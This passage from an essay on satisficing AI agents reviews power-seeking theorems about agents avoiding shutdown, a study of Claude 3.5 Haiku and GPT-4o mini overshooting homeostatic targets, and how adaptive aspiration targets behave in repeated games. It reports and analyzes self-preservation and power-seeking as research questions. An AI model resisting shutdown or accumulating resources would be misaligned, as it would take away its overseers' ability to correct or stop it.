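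The simple learners in repeated games do not plan, so they would rewrite themselves only if doing so were one of the actions they could select at random. If the payoff met their aspiration level, they would treat self-rewriting like any other satisfactory action.

### Whether satisficers seek power

A satisficer might also resist being switched off or try to gain resources, because both help with many goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that a tendency to stay alive and keep options open doesn't require maximizing. In their simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. They assigned scores of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways.

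| Player | Favors survival | Indifferent | Favors death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Satisficer with a target of 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

This satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that score at least 3. When death scores 0, it always survives. Otherwise death and one survival outcome both score at least 3, so it survives half the time. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if survival offers n matching outcomes for each one that death offers, at least n times as many assignments of scores lead a satisficer to favor survival as lead it to favor death. They proved the same for quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

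Both players survive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments, as does a player that ignores the scores and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The theorem therefore reflects how many options survival leaves open. It shows that a target alone won't make an agent accept being switched off, but not that a satisficer would work hard to stay alive.

Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers rules that depend only on the expected scores of the options, so it does not cover a quantilizer that starts from human behavior, or an agent like Dima and colleagues' that gives extra weight to familiar actions. They also say that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, where he argues that such theorems fail to establish the kind of power-seeking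 that would threaten humanity.

### Whether language models can stop at enough

Homeostatic goals also limit how much of something an agent pursues, because too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues for such goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could pursue them over many steps.

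Each model played ten runs of 100 steps in each of four tasks. It saw its full history and received a separate score for each objective. In the homeostasis tasks, the model chose how much to add to a quantity that also changed at random. It gained a point for each unit it added, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of deviation.

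Both models usually succeeded with a single quantity. With two independent quantities, they sometimes behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then let one run out of control.

- In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 units too high.
- In another, it gradually increased its additions from 15 to 325 units. In step 99 it gained 325 points for adding to the quantity and lost about 110,000 because the quantity was far too high.

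In a third task, the models divided ten units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns, and an even split scored best. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gave everything to the first objective, and the totals went from 110 and 120 to 1,076 and 154. Telling the models explicitly to balance the objectives helped but did not prevent such failures. In the fourth task, harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little.

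Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often the failures occurred. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The failures also differ from those in the safety argument, because the models scored badly on the objectives they were given. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one explanation, that the models copied their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results. The models had only a description of their targets, so the experiment provides no evidence about agents with a built-in satisficing rule. It does suggest that a model told about a limit will not reliably stop there.

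### When targets adapt and other agents respond

In most of these designs, the user sets a single agent's target, whereas learners in repeated games adjust their own targets and have partners who respond to their actions. A fixed target can leave two learners satisfied with mutual defection, as Bendor and colleagues showed, or let a constant defector exploit a win-stay, lose-shift player. A target that follows payoffs is open to pumping, as Crandall and Goodrich showed. These results are about simple learners in games, so their implications for AI systems are inferences, as is the rest of the analysis below.

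An upper limit does not by itself make a fixed target safe. Suppose an agent like that of Dima and colleagues aims for an average of exactly 2 points a round and models the partner as cooperating half the time. Cooperating would then yield an average of 1.5 and defecting 2.5, so the agent does each half the time. If the partner always defects, the agent averages 0.5, the same as a win-stay, lose-shift player. The agent is guaranteed to meet its target only if its model of the partner is correct, which is difficult to achieve when the partner is also learning.

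An adapting target can bring back the pressure to gain more. Suppose an S-algorithm player has a target of 3 and a partner that always cooperates, and the player rarely slips and takes the action it didn't intend. After one accidental defection, the player gets 4 and keeps defecting. With a fixed target, the next slip returns it to cooperation, where a payoff of 3 meets the target, so it cooperates until it slips again. It therefore defects about half the time in the long run.

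With an adapting target and λ = 0.99, the first payoff of 4 is enough to raise the target to 3.01. A payoff of 3 is now too low, so the learner defects almost all the time and soon returns to defecting after any later slip into cooperation. Satisficing becomes optimizing here because the target lies between the best and second-best payoffs.

The S-algorithm still has a limit that a maximizer lacks, since its target never rises above the larger of its starting value and its highest past payoff. But the learner may have to start high to avoid settling for mutual defection, and even SALT, with its security guarantee, relies on high targets to find cooperation. Choosing modest targets for safety therefore conflicts with helping these learners cooperate.

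One compromise would be to let the target fall freely but cap how high it can rise. With a cap of 3 in the running game, a learner could still settle on defection against a constant defector, and receiving a payoff of 4 would not make it dissatisfied with mutual cooperation. The cap would not prevent pumping, because an opponent could still raise the target from 1 to 3. Someone would also have to choose the cap, and a learner that sees only its own payoffs cannot tell whether 3 is a fair share or most of the available gain.
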